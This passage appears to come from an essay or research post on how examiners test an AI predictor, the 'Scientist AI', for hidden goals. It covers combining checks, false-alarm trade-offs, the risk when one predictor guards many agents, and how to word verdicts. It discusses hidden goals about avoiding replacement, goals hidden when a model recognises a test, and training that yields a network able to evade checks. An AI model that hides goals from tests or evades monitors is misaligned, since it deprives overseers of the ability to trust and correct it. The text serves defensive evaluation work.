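Doctors face the same choice when they combine tests for a disease. If they require two positive results, the chance of detecting the disease is the product of the two tests' separate chances, according to Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests*. Two tests that each detect 72% of cases would together detect only 52%.

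Independence between the checks is a strong assumption. If all four checks raised false alarms on the same systems, the strictest rule would reject 10% of harmless systems. If no two checks raised false alarms on the same system, it would reject 40%. Shared weaknesses would raise the rate of missed goals above 0.6%, as they did for checks on a single definition.

The lenient rule suits questions where the main worry is wrongly ascribing a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Requiring both is reasonable for someone deciding whether a chatbot really has desires, but a developer who applied that standard to safety would approve the lookup table as safe, because it has the dispositions but lacks the representations.

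Developers can also report a separate verdict for each definition, which keeps information that a single answer loses. For example, a system that passes a causal-intervention test but fails a behavioural one may have a fixed habit, which calls for a different remedy from a goal it would change its behaviour to pursue. However, four verdicts don't determine whether to use the system, and a developer could advertise only the most favourable one. Developers can address both problems by publishing all four and deciding before testing which results would rule out which uses.

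### A predictor that guards other systems

The harms from the two kinds of error are especially unequal when a predictor guards other systems. Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the Scientist AI's probability estimator has to be neutral. The part that generates ideas may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates them. They also suggest using another copy of the system to screen users' questions. A hidden goal in the estimator could therefore undermine several protections at once. If the same estimator guarded 1,000 agents, that goal could affect the checks on all of them.

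The table helps to show how much this matters. Suppose developers test 1,000 networks, of which 200 have hidden goals. If they reject a network when one check finds a goal, rather than requiring two, they catch about 13 more hidden goals and wrongly reject about 233 more harmless networks. The stricter rule is worthwhile if missing a goal is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. For a guard it probably is, although a false alarm also reduces safety if agents run without a guard while developers investigate.

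Some of the stricter rule's false alarms are predictable, a problem the table doesn't show. A guard has to anticipate what agents will plan, so a capable guard may well contain a search, as the predictor that models a planner does. Examiners should therefore flag a search only if it selects the guard's own answers, and treat each alarm as a reason for further tests.

If developers respond to alarms by adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they may end up with a network that evades the checks. Discarding versions of the network because of the effects of their released answers would also violate consequence invariance, which Bengio and colleagues apply even to selection for good effects.

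A guard's most dangerous error is underestimating harm, because overestimating it usually leads only to a withheld answer or a blocked action. Examiners should therefore focus on whether anything other than evidence about harm lowers the guard's estimates.

### The wording of a verdict

A useful verdict specifies the definition, the outcomes measured, the inputs tested and the kinds of goal that the tests can't exclude. Here is an example for an imaginary guard, with invented figures:

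Examiners tested version 3 of this predictor, with frozen weights and no memory between questions, as a guard for coding agents. They used the causal-intervention definition and looked for goals concerning three outcomes: whether the agent's action goes ahead, whether the developer replaces the predictor, and the developer's share price. They used 30,000 questions sampled from ordinary use and 2,000 about rare emergencies. For each outcome, they asked every question in two versions that differed only in how a high estimate of harm would affect that outcome. Follow-up questions confirmed that the predictor had understood the difference. No estimate shifted by more than two percentage points in a direction that served any of the three outcomes, so the examiners found no goal concerning them. With the same test, they found 18 of 20 goals that another team had planted in copies of the network.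 They cannot exclude smaller shifts, goals concerning other outcomes, goals that affect fewer than about one ordinary question in 10,000, goals that the predictor hides when it recognises a test, or fixed habits that cause harm without adapting. The verdict no longer holds if the developer retrains the predictor, gives it a memory or lets software choose actions from its answers.

The phrase "not an agent" leaves out all of this. Under the causal-intervention definition, even the lookup table that hoards electricity is not an agent. The phrase also omits that the verdict might stop applying if somebody connected the predictor to other software.

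The published claims about the Scientist AI differ in the same way. LawZero titled its July 2026 press release "An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda". The paper's claim is narrower. It covers a specified harmful event and limit on risk, and excludes misuse, agents built around the predictor, and questions that attackers design to manipulate it. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably expect protection against all three.

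Most people will shorten a verdict that is as long as the example, and headline writers have to. "No goal found concerning approval, replacement or share price" would fit in a headline, and readers would still know which outcomes the examiners tested.
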